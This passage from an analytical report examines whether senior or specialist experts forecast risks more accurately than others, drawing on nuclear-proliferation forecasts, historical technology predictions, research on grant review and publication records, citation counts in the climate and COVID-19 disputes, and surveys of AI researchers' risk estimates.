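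The answer scale caused more trouble. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the researchers told participants to round down any probability closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects Brier scores. To avoid infinite penalties in the logarithmic scores, the researchers replaced each zero with 1%, and the specialists again did better on proliferation and no better on borders. However, the scale cannot distinguish a 4% risk from a 0.4% risk, which is roughly the size of the disagreement about human extinction between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

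With so few events, one chance outcome could have changed the scores, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, to 0.43. If weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage would have been 0.36. Specialists and generalists would still have scored about equally on border forecasts if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent.

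The results are much more fragile on nuclear war, the study's closest question to one about long-run risk. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the specialists have the better Brier score on the two periods that have ended, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. One run of history cannot show which group was closer to the true risk. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for those 25 years (own calculation).

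Forecasts for different lengths of time can also be checked for consistency with each other, whatever happens. If the risk stays the same and each period is independent, a probability *f* for one period implies a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* over *T* periods. The specialists' 5% for ten years implies 40% for a hundred, which is exactly what they forecast. The generalists' 13% implies 75%, far above their forecast of 42% (own calculation, treating each group's average as one person's forecast). The generalists' two figures are consistent only if they expected the risk to fall steeply. The specialists' consistency here may be partly luck, because expertise had no significant effect on consistency in the proliferation and border forecasts.

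Specialists and generalists gave almost the same forecasts for the whole century, so the specialists' better record is no reason to revise either figure. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust gave lower 100-year estimates for nuclear war (correlation −0.77). On average, the two groups held almost identical opinions about deterrence. But two proliferation specialists with different views of deterrence could know the same facts about centrifuges and still disagree sharply about whether there would be a nuclear war within the century.

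### Predictions about technology from 1890 to 1940

Most other checks of long-range forecasts start from old publications. For *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), Wise collected predictions Americans had made about new technology and its effects. Fewer than half had come true by the 1970s, even counting those still in the process of coming true. Counting those as successes is a lenient way to handle loosely dated predictions, and it relies heavily on the scorer's judgement.

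Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, puts the number of predictions in Wise's study at 1,556 and says that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better. In both accounts, any advantage was small. A moderate advantage could have been detected in a sample this large. If people with relevant expertise made half of the predictions, and the predictions were independent, a gap of about five percentage points in their success rate would have been statistically significant (own calculation).

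Armstrong cites Wise's result in support of a broader theory that a little expertise improves forecasts of change and more expertise adds nothing. He advises, "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." That goes too far for questions such as nuclear proliferation, where specialists did much better than educated generalists. The advice is more defensible for choosing among specialists, because the studies that measured rank or years of experience mostly found little benefit from either.

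Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. An inventor in 1900 might have foreseen that aeroplanes would fly across oceans, but not what they would do to cities in wartime. Risk questions are about effects, so even this modest success rate probably overstates how accurately people predict risks.

### Large collections of long-range forecasts

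The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology to learn how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasters were mostly teams at organisations such as NASA, the United Nations and the research institute RAND, and they covered subjects including population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

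Mullins's team used a dictionary of fixed meanings for ambiguous words and excluded eight forecasts as impossible to assess. They also rated how much interpretation each remaining forecast needed, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. They could establish the outcomes of 435 of the 761 usable forecasts. They counted a forecast as correct if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

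By this rule, 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column covers only events that eventually happened.

| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating trends with numbers | 80 | 48% | 5 years |
| Analysing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% | 7 years |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% | 5 years |
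| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 7 years |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 10 years |

Asking experts had the lowest success rate of any method in the table, below even the 21% that Mullins calculated for random guesses, though the difference from guessing was not statistically significant. But nearly all the forecasts in that row come from a single RAND report of 1964. If that report's questions were unusually hard or loosely worded, they would lower the success rate for expert opinion as a whole. Experts also use the other methods in the table, as when a NASA engineer extrapolates the performance of rockets. The study therefore does not show whether experts forecast better than other people, and it has no data on whether senior experts forecast better than junior ones.

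The scoring rule creates some odd failures. For example, if a 1964 forecast said the army would have a certain device by 1984, the rule accepts any date from 1978 to 1990. If the army got the device in 1975, the forecast fails, even though the army would have had the device by 1984, as predicted. Open Philanthropy criticises the rule for treating every forecast as a prediction about when something first happens, and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. It also doubts the comparison with random guesses.

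*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), an earlier study by the same firm, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A rule based on dates may therefore be especially hard on experts. For many dangers, whether they occur matters more than when. However, Mullins's data do not show that experts were better at predicting whether an event would occur. Only about a third of the expert opinions had come true at any date, compared with about two thirds of the numerical trend forecasts (own calculation).

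### Military technology

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) reach a far more optimistic conclusion. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. The forecasts came from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, the findings of an army project and a novel by an army intelligence officer.

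Ten senior army scientists, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted if any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

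The same difference appears in a check of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Albright reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were. A panel of eight experts made these judgements afterwards, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Computing had been improving steadily for years, which probably made it easier to forecast for anyone who followed the trend, whatever their seniority.

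Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements such as "growing role of information" and reworded the rest. They scored a forecast that a weapon was possible, given enough progress in research, as a claim that it would exist by 2020, which penalises careful writers. They also published their scores in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, still give the accuracy as 76% or better.

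The five sources did not always agree. The scholar predicted that ground and air vehicles would not carry electromagnetic guns, for example, while the novelist put one on a gunship. Kott and Perconti decided against comparing the sources' accuracy, because a novelist writes to entertain and the scholar had discussed uncertainties that the study's scoring ignored. That was fair to the forecasters, but it means the study provides no evidence on whether experts did better than anyone else.

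The success rates in these studies depend heavily on the scoring rules and the choice of documents. Kott and Perconti give Fye's success rate for forecasts of 11 years or more as 14%. Mullins found 35% when applying the same 30% rule to different documents. Kott and Perconti's own 76% comes from a rule that counts technologies arriving at any time before the deadline and gives partial credit, so these figures don't show that army forecasters are five times as good as others.

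### Expert estimates of energy costs

Cost forecasts are easier to check than most predictions because people keep measuring costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, who gave ranges as well as best guesses. The others came from simple formulas based on past costs. One formula assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and another that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles.

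The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to those costs. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. This matters for risk because a technology that becomes cheap sooner than expected also reaches careless and malicious users sooner.

Listeners can't correct for this error by assuming that experts always expect too little progress. The experts in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress on hydrogen, which turned out more expensive than they had forecast. A formula also can't replace experts on most risk questions, because it extrapolates from past measurements, and there are none for a danger that has not yet appeared.

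### Weaknesses of retrospective studies

Researchers using old publications can score only the predictions that survive in print. Editors have tended to prefer striking predictions, and few people publish lists of inventions they expect to fail. This selection also makes it hard to compare senior and junior forecasters. A junior engineer whose forecast survives from 1910 was probably unusual in some way, so the juniors in such a collection may be closer to the seniors in ability than juniors generally were. Tetlock and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the forecasts themselves.

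Old forecasts also seldom state a probability. A scientist might list ten possible disasters and privately give each a 10% chance. If one happens, the scientist was perfectly calibrated, but a study that counts hits and misses would record nine errors. This problem affects warnings more than predictions of new gadgets, because a danger can deserve attention at a probability well below 50%.

Vague wording also makes old forecasts hard to score. One of the RAND forecasts was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Readers today can easily take this to mean the internet. Open Philanthropy points out that the forecast could be true of different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Scorers have to choose a meaning when they already know what happened, so they may be generous to forecasts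 that resemble the present. Researchers could reduce this bias by having a separate group decide what each forecast means without knowing the outcome, but that is difficult when the outcome is as well known as the internet.

In one of their measures, Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area of research that had advanced and was still receiving investment. By this measure, 89% of the forecasts were correct, but an army that reads a forecast can make it correct by funding the research.

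Most of these studies score forecasts on whether a technology arrived, not on the damage it did. Someone who predicted in 1925 that most American families would own a car would count as right, even if they had seen nothing wrong with putting lead in petrol. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also did not count important technologies that none of their sources had predicted, which they call a more profound limitation than the vague wording. This may be the most serious gap for assessing risk forecasts, since the worst error an expert can make is to miss a danger completely.

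## Publication records and expertise in adjacent fields

Nuclear proliferation specialists in Tetlock's long-range exercise and social scientists in Grossmann's tournaments, both described earlier, forecast more accurately than others on topics they had published on. Someone worried about a new technology often can't find an eminent researcher who has published on its risks, because the field's leading figures have mostly published on how to make the technology work. Their papers are easy to count, but it is harder to tell how much a person who has written a hundred papers on one subject knows about another.

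### The pivot penalty

One approach is to follow researchers who change subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues did this in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), using 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. For papers, they measured the distance from an author's earlier work by comparing references. Let *a* be a list of how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and *b* the same list for the new paper. Treating the two lists as vectors,

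distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The distance is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

A hypothetical geneticist works on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. In her earlier papers, 70% of the references are to molecular biology, 25% to genetics and 5% to ecology. If the references in her next paper split 60%, 35% and 5% across the same fields, its distance from her earlier papers is 0.02. If she instead writes about whether a gene drive could spread into a neighbouring country, and the split is 10%, 20% and 70%, the distance is 0.72 (own calculation, treating each field as a single journal).

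Hill and colleagues found that a paper's impact falls steeply with its distance from its authors' earlier work. Of the papers closest to that earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the most distant papers. The penalty appears in all fields, at all career stages and at all levels of productivity, and it has grown over the decades. Senior and productive researchers may start from a higher level, but they also lose impact when they move away from their earlier work.

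Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper and had some use for it, but not that it was accurate. Researchers may cite a paper to refute it, and a newcomer's correct paper can go uncited because nobody in the field knows the author. The pivot penalty could therefore reflect weaker knowledge, weaker connections or both.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps a little to separate these, because it studies people with hardly any reputation to lose. Applicants to doctoral programmes already face a penalty if they come from another discipline, but a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of it. That could mean that connections matter, or that such a referee can vouch for knowledge the application doesn't show.

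The few outsiders whom admissions committees let in were less likely to graduate than their classmates and no more likely to produce exceptional research. If the committees were simply prejudiced against outsiders, those they admitted should have been unusually good and done better than their classmates. So the committees' doubts probably had some basis, though difficulty in finding a supervisor or fitting in could also explain the result.

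The evidence is mixed. *Become a better you* (2021) examined the records of more than 14,000 scientists and found that those who changed direction more were more likely to see their citations rise, and by a larger proportion. Moves into fashionable fields did not explain this. However, a change of direction can only be measured in scientists who kept publishing afterwards, so the data leave out anyone whose move failed so completely that they stopped. Researchers may also tend to move after a bad spell, when their citations were likely to recover anyway. These problems do not prove the finding wrong, but together they make it weak evidence that moving improves anyone's work.

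### Judging work near to one's own

Researchers who review grant applications judge other people's work, which is closer to what a government asks of them when it wants advice on a risk. Reviewers who work in an applicant's area may be both better informed and more biased. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure the two effects separately at the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research.

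Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Good scientists attract more citations, so comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who had none would not isolate bias. Li instead compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Li's appendix shows that these applicants were of similar quality. If those cited by more permanent members still do better, favouritism is the likely reason.

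Li's 2013 working paper states explicitly that reviewers favoured applicants in their own area. But Li found that they were also better at telling which projects were good, as measured mainly by later citations, which the reviewers could not have known. *Do experts really know better?*, from the American Economic Association, includes a chart adapted from the study, which shows that funding decisions tracked later citations more closely when reviewers had cited the applicant. The benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing close reviewers with impartial ones might have made the decisions worse.

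In an invented example, two reviewers score two proposals, one of which is better by one unit. One reviewer is a specialist whose scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 units in her own area and 1.5 units outside it. She also adds half a unit to proposals in her area out of loyalty. The other reviewer has no loyalty to either area and an error of 1.5 units on everything.

| Comparison | Chance of picking the better proposal |
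|---|---|
| Specialist, both proposals in her area | 84% |
| Specialist, only the better one in her area | 82% |
| Specialist, only the worse one in her area | 62% |
| Impartial reviewer, any two proposals | 68% |

The specialist is right 72% of the time on average when the two proposals come from different areas, so she still beats the impartial reviewer. When both come from her area, she favors them equally, so her loyalty doesn't affect the comparison. A pioneer with the same kind of bias might rank five designs correctly by danger while underestimating how dangerous each one is.

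A listener who knew the direction and size of a bias could correct for it, but could not do the same for errors that come from ignorance. On direction, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers were harsher on work near their own.

They ran their experiment at an American medical school that was awarding grants for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 faculty members received 15 of the 150 proposals at random and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. The reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals. A librarian labelled the proposals with the subject terms used to index medical papers. The researchers then calculated how far each proposal was from each reviewer's publications, using a cosine as Hill and colleagues did.

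The most distant reviewers scored a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.5 (own calculation from the published standard error). For comparison, the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. The researchers invited equal numbers of senior and junior faculty and found no significant evidence that seniority or years since graduation changed the effect of distance. But all the reviewers were accomplished, averaging 101 publications each, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

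Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Self-interest fits the data less well, because reviewers were not especially harsh on the closest proposals or on close proposals that were also novel, where a rival would be most threatening. But nobody observed how good the proposals were, so the specialists may have been right to give low scores, or they may have dwelt on small defects.

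The choice of reviewer could greatly affect which proposals won. When the researchers ranked proposals by the closest reviewers' scores, the average proposal moved 32 places from its original rank. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by 50 places on average (own calculation). Some of the 32-place movement must be due to chance, because scores from a few reviewers are noisier than an average over about fourteen.

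Li's reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed them in committee, while the medical school's reviewers saw only the text. Perhaps scientists are generous to colleagues in their own area but strict about the ideas. If so, the way a government asks for advice could change the advice it gets. A pioneer asked to look for flaws in a safety plan might be severe if the plan is anonymous but lenient if it comes from a former student.

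The medical school's reviewers also gave low scores to the most novel proposals, which combined subject terms that had rarely or never appeared together in a paper. In an analysis of 689 scores, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Early warnings about a technology often combine subjects in this way, so an expert panel may undervalue them. However, the researchers accept that very novel ideas may actually be worse on average.

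Both studies involve fairly small distances in expertise. Boudreau and colleagues point out that their reviewers were all medical researchers, separated by distances more like those between subfields than between whole fields. The question of how an altered mosquito population would change a continent's ecology is further from the geneticist's expertise.

### Counting papers in the climate dispute

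When scientists disagree in public, people sometimes count publications to see which side has more expertise. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) did this for 1,372 researchers who had taken a position on whether human emissions had caused much of the warming of the previous half century. They classed researchers as "convinced" if they had helped write the physical science volume of a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or had signed one of four policy statements, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed statements or petitions expressing doubt. Anderegg and colleagues then used Google Scholar to count each person's climate papers and citations.

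Researchers unconvinced of human-caused climate change made up only 2.5% of the 200 researchers with the most climate papers, according to Scientific American. About 80% of the unconvinced had fewer than the 20 papers the study required, which left 93. That implies that the unconvinced had made up about a third of the original list (own calculation). Researchers with longer publication records on the topic were more likely to be convinced. The one unconvinced researcher in the top 50 complained that the study had relied on a statement he signed in 1992.

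Anderegg and colleagues answered several objections from critics in a commentary on the website RealClimate. One objection was that people who sign statements or write IPCC reports are not a random sample of scientists. The researchers accepted that they could not speak for scientists who had stayed silent, but they pointed to surveys that had reached similar results by asking scientists directly. In one survey, 97% of actively publishing climate researchers said that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures.

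Some critics also wanted to count only specialists in detecting climate change and attributing it to causes, since an IPCC author might study something else. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would shrink the convinced group considerably and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced group. They also argued that much of the best evidence comes from the basic physics of greenhouse gases, which scientists understood long before anyone did attribution studies. Both replies seem reasonable, but the dispute shows how much a count of experts depends on which specialties one includes.

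The most serious objection is that the counts may be circular. If journals reject dissenting papers, dissenters will have short publication lists however much they know. Even if journals are fair, the larger side has more people to cite its papers. Bodenstein (2010), in *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility*, objected to treating publication figures as a measure of expertise. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to Bodenstein*, answered with data on the relative size of the two communities.

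A better answer to the charge of circularity is to compare the training people had before they published anything. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of a sample of published climate scientists. Nearly half of the others in the unconvinced sample worked in geology. Unfair journals could not have caused these differences in training, so the difference in expertise was probably real, though unfair journals may have inflated the gap in publication counts.

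The majority's view has held up well since 2010, which is one success for counting papers on the specific topic. But that field already had decades of measurements. A new technology may have no such literature, in which case almost nobody on either side will have written 20 papers about its risks.

A later comparison found an even larger gap. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, started with 386 climate contrarians and found that only 224 had any publication in the study's dataset of climate research. They compared these 224 with the 224 most cited climate scientists, who had published 12,665 papers to the contrarians' 3,367. Some gap was inevitable because they chose the scientists for their citations. In an addendum, they explain that papers in a neighbouring field such as meteorology did not count, even if the author was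 very accomplished. They also published a correction that removed individuals' names from several figures.

Publication and citation counts can also undervalue a relevant expert for decades. Charles David Keeling began the continuous measurements that showed carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere. He published only two or three papers a year on average, and *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* found no significant rise in citations to his work until about 1995, when the field took off. Someone choosing climate advisers by citations in 1985 could easily have overlooked him.

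### Counting citations in the COVID-19 dispute

In autumn 2020, two groups of scientists published rival proposals for handling the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration favoured protecting people at high risk and was much more critical of lockdowns. The John Snow Memorandum questioned whether this selective protection was possible and called it unethical to aim for herd immunity through infection. Supporters of the memorandum often described the declaration as a fringe view. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, tested that description in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (2022).

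Ioannidis looked up the 47 original signatories of the declaration and the 34 of the memorandum in a database of the most cited 2% of authors in each scientific field. The database ranks people by a combination of six citation measures, which adjust for things like the number of co-authors. He also counted their followers on Twitter.

| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
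| Top-cited over their careers | 20 | 11 |
| Top-cited in 2019 | 19 | 14 |
| Top-cited on either measure | 21 | 15 |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Had more than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

On the combined measure, 45% of the first group and 44% of the second were top-cited. The groups are so small that these figures are compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction (own calculation). Ioannidis concluded that both documents had many eminent supporters, and that the memorandum's advantage on Twitter may have made its view look dominant.

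*The epidemiologists and the Kardashians, and the difficulty of introducing satire* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that Ioannidis set out to learn whether the declaration was a minority view among experts, but measured only the standing of some people who signed. Their standing doesn't show how many other experts disagreed. Suppose a field has 200 top-cited researchers and 180 of them reject a declaration. The other 20 could all sign it, which would match the actual declaration's 20 signatories with top-cited careers. The list of names would be impressive even though only one in ten leading researchers supported the declaration.

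Ioannidis also drew random samples of 30 names from the longer lists of signatories, and found five top-cited scientists in the declaration's sample and three in the memorandum's. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because those people had also chosen to sign. As Ioannidis acknowledges, most of the world's most influential scientists signed neither document.

In responses on the journal's website, Michael Rigby called it a fatal flaw to assume that citations and Twitter activity correlate with scientific quality or influence on policy. Others objected to the Kardashian index, which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by 43.3 × *C*^0.32, where *C* is the scientist's total citations. The divisor is the expected number of followers, about 825 for a scientist with 10,000 citations, so 50,000 followers would give that scientist an index of about 61 (own calculation). The signatories with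 more than 50,000 followers scored between 363 and 2,569. Orac (2022), in *john ioannidis vs the science kardashian*, complains that the index began as a joke about scientists' obsession with citation metrics and that neither Ioannidis nor the reviewers seem to have noticed. Gelman first read Ioannidis's whole article as satire, then decided after some discussion that it was partly serious.

For anyone choosing an adviser, the larger problem is that the study counted eminence in any field. The key signatories' fields included philosophy, geography, meteorology, experimental psychology, epidemiology and virology. A leading gastroenterologist added as much to a side's total as a leading expert on epidemics. Some breadth is useful, since lockdowns affect schools and mental health as well as infections. But because the totals treat all these fields alike, we can't tell from them which side knew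 more about the questions in dispute.

This may be why the two disputes gave such different results. Anderegg and colleagues counted papers on the topic and found a large gap between the sides, while Ioannidis counted citations of all kinds and found almost none. Neither method tests who was right, and Ioannidis agrees. He had already argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth.

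### Age and new ideas

Long publication records mostly belong to older researchers. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because it persuades them. If that were generally true, senior scientists would be poor judges of newly discovered dangers. *Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) tested this idea on British scientists' reactions to Darwin's theory of evolution. Older scientists were somewhat slower to accept the theory, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.3 (own calculation), so a scientist's age would have been little help in guessing their view of the theory.

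In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how research areas changed after 452 eminent life scientists died early. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, and other people published more. Many of the new papers came from outsiders who drew on different literature, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading figures while they were alive.

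The study suggests a problem with consulting a field that has one dominant figure. If younger colleagues avoid subjects where they might have to contradict a pioneer, the published literature will make them appear to agree with the pioneer more than they do in private. The study did not measure whether the eminent scientists resisted new ideas, or whether the newcomers were right.

### Reading one researcher's record

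Suppose a government wants to know whether a gene drive released in one country could spread through a continent over fifty years. It is considering two advisers, the geneticist from the earlier example and an ecologist who studies how introduced species spread. The geneticist has published 200 papers, including 40 in the last five years and two on risk. All the figures in the table are invented, and the last row assumes there are 600 papers on this kind of risk.

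| | Geneticist | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Papers in all | 200 | 30 |
| Papers in the last five years | 40 | 9 |
| Papers on risk | 2 | 22 |
| Risk papers that they have cited | 70 | 310 |

The geneticist has 20 times as many total citations, though most of them may be to methods she published before 2010. *Political expression of academics on Twitter* avoids this problem by rating academics' general credibility on citations to their recent work, compared with others in the same field. It assesses their expertise in a subject separately, based on their recent publications.

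Her 40 recent papers are better evidence that she is up to date on gene drives. But they average eight a year, and the head of a large laboratory can be an author on that many without doing much of the work on any of them. The government could check which ones she led and ask her about the details of a few.

The geneticist's two risk papers are 1% of her output, while the ecologist has written 22. The ecologist has also cited more of the risk literature, 52% compared with the geneticist's 12%. These citation figures only roughly indicate what each has read, since researchers may only skim a paper they cite and leave out many they have read.

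The figure of two also depends on what counts as a paper on risk. Suppose she has written another 15 papers on how quickly mutations stop a gene drive from working. None has "risk" in its title, but they bear on it, because a drive that fails within ten generations is unlikely to spread across a continent. Counting them, she has 17, not far behind the ecologist.

None of these counts would show that she kept altered mosquitoes in large cages for three years and never published the results because the drive failed. Nor would they show that she has read the ecological literature closely to teach it, or that she spent six years on a national biosafety committee that reviewed every application for a field trial. She may also have seen confidential data from a company's trials. Any of this could make her much better informed than a person with two papers appears to be.

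Learning about a geneticist's other experience, such as service on a biosafety committee, can be more informative than counting more of her publications. Suppose that one in five geneticists with similar publication records knows the risk literature well. If 60% of those who know it have served on a biosafety committee, and only 10% of the others have, then learning that she served raises the chance that she knows it from 20% to 60% (own calculation). A short test of the literature's main concepts, like the one Field gave to AI researchers, would measure her knowledge more directly.

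Confidential access is the hardest of these to assess. The government can't easily check what she saw, and the agreement that gave her access may forbid her to describe it. The company may also have chosen what to show her. If she says unpublished data have reassured her, the government should ask for permission to let the ecologist see the same data.

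## Surveys of researchers' opinions about risk

Surveys can show how much senior and junior researchers disagree about a danger, but not which group is right. If professors and doctoral students both put the chance of a catastrophe at about 5%, it makes no difference to the estimate which group one believes.

### AI researchers by citations and experience

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI venues. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The first survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers' region predicted their answers, but their citations and seniority did not.

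AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also breaks down opinions about risk by seniority. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day and divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%. The table shows that share for respondents above various seniority thresholds.

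| Measure of seniority | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. The share falls from left to right in every row, but by at most 6.4 percentage points. The three rows are not independent evidence, because someone with 10,000 citations has usually been in the field for a long time.

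Some of these groups must be small. AI Impacts looked up citations for a random sample of 369 respondents but has not published how many passed each threshold. The figure of 56.3% could come from nine people out of 16, which would give a margin of error of ±24 points (own calculation).

The lowest figure in the table, 48.0% for people with 20 or more years in their field, is about ten points below the overall share. That gap would be statistically significant only if the group had at least about 100 members (own calculation). It probably had fewer, since half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, and a related chart of forecasts by time in the field covers only 208 people.

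The gap may still be real. If half of the respondents had been in their field for at least five years, about 61% of the newcomers gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 54% of the others (own calculation). People who have worked on AI for decades may remember earlier predictions that didn't come true, or people who worry about AI may have been more likely to move into it recently. The difference is smaller when experience is measured by time since starting a PhD, which ignores such moves.

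The 5% threshold also groups researchers who say 5% with those who say 50%, so the table can't show whether the senior researchers who meet it are more or less worried than the junior ones who do.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, also compares forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything. As in 2016, citations and time in the field had no significant effect, but forecasts differed by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median probability of human extinction from AI was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe.

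Grace and colleagues describe a survey of 216 computer science professors that allows another rough comparison. Of the professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. Among respondents to the 2023 survey, who included many people below the rank of professor, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The questions differed, but the results don't suggest that professors are much more or less hopeful than other researchers.

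An earlier survey seems to show a difference. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, one of them the 100 most cited authors in AI. The 29 of these authors who replied gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, while the average across all four groups was 18%. They also expected human-level AI about ten years later than the four groups did overall.

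However, most of the other respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on building artificial general intelligence, and people interested in those subjects may be unusually worried about them. The 2023 respondents, a better sample of ordinary AI researchers, averaged 9% on nearly the same question. The eminent authors' 8% was typical by that standard, though ten eventful years separate the two surveys.

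### Senior researchers who did not answer

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, so only about one in ten of them did. The study of cancer researchers' forecasts had the same problem.

Having too few senior researchers in a survey sample matters little if their opinions are similar to everyone else's. If 30% of the researchers contacted had at least 1,000 citations, weighting the responses to match that share would raise the proportion of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to 57.9% (own calculation).

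Nonresponse would matter much more if the senior researchers who answered had different views from those who did not. Suppose that only 30% of the highly cited researchers who did not answer would have given the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share for all highly cited researchers would then be about 33%, not the 59% in the table (own calculation). Reweighting cannot correct this, because nobody knows what the nonrespondents think.

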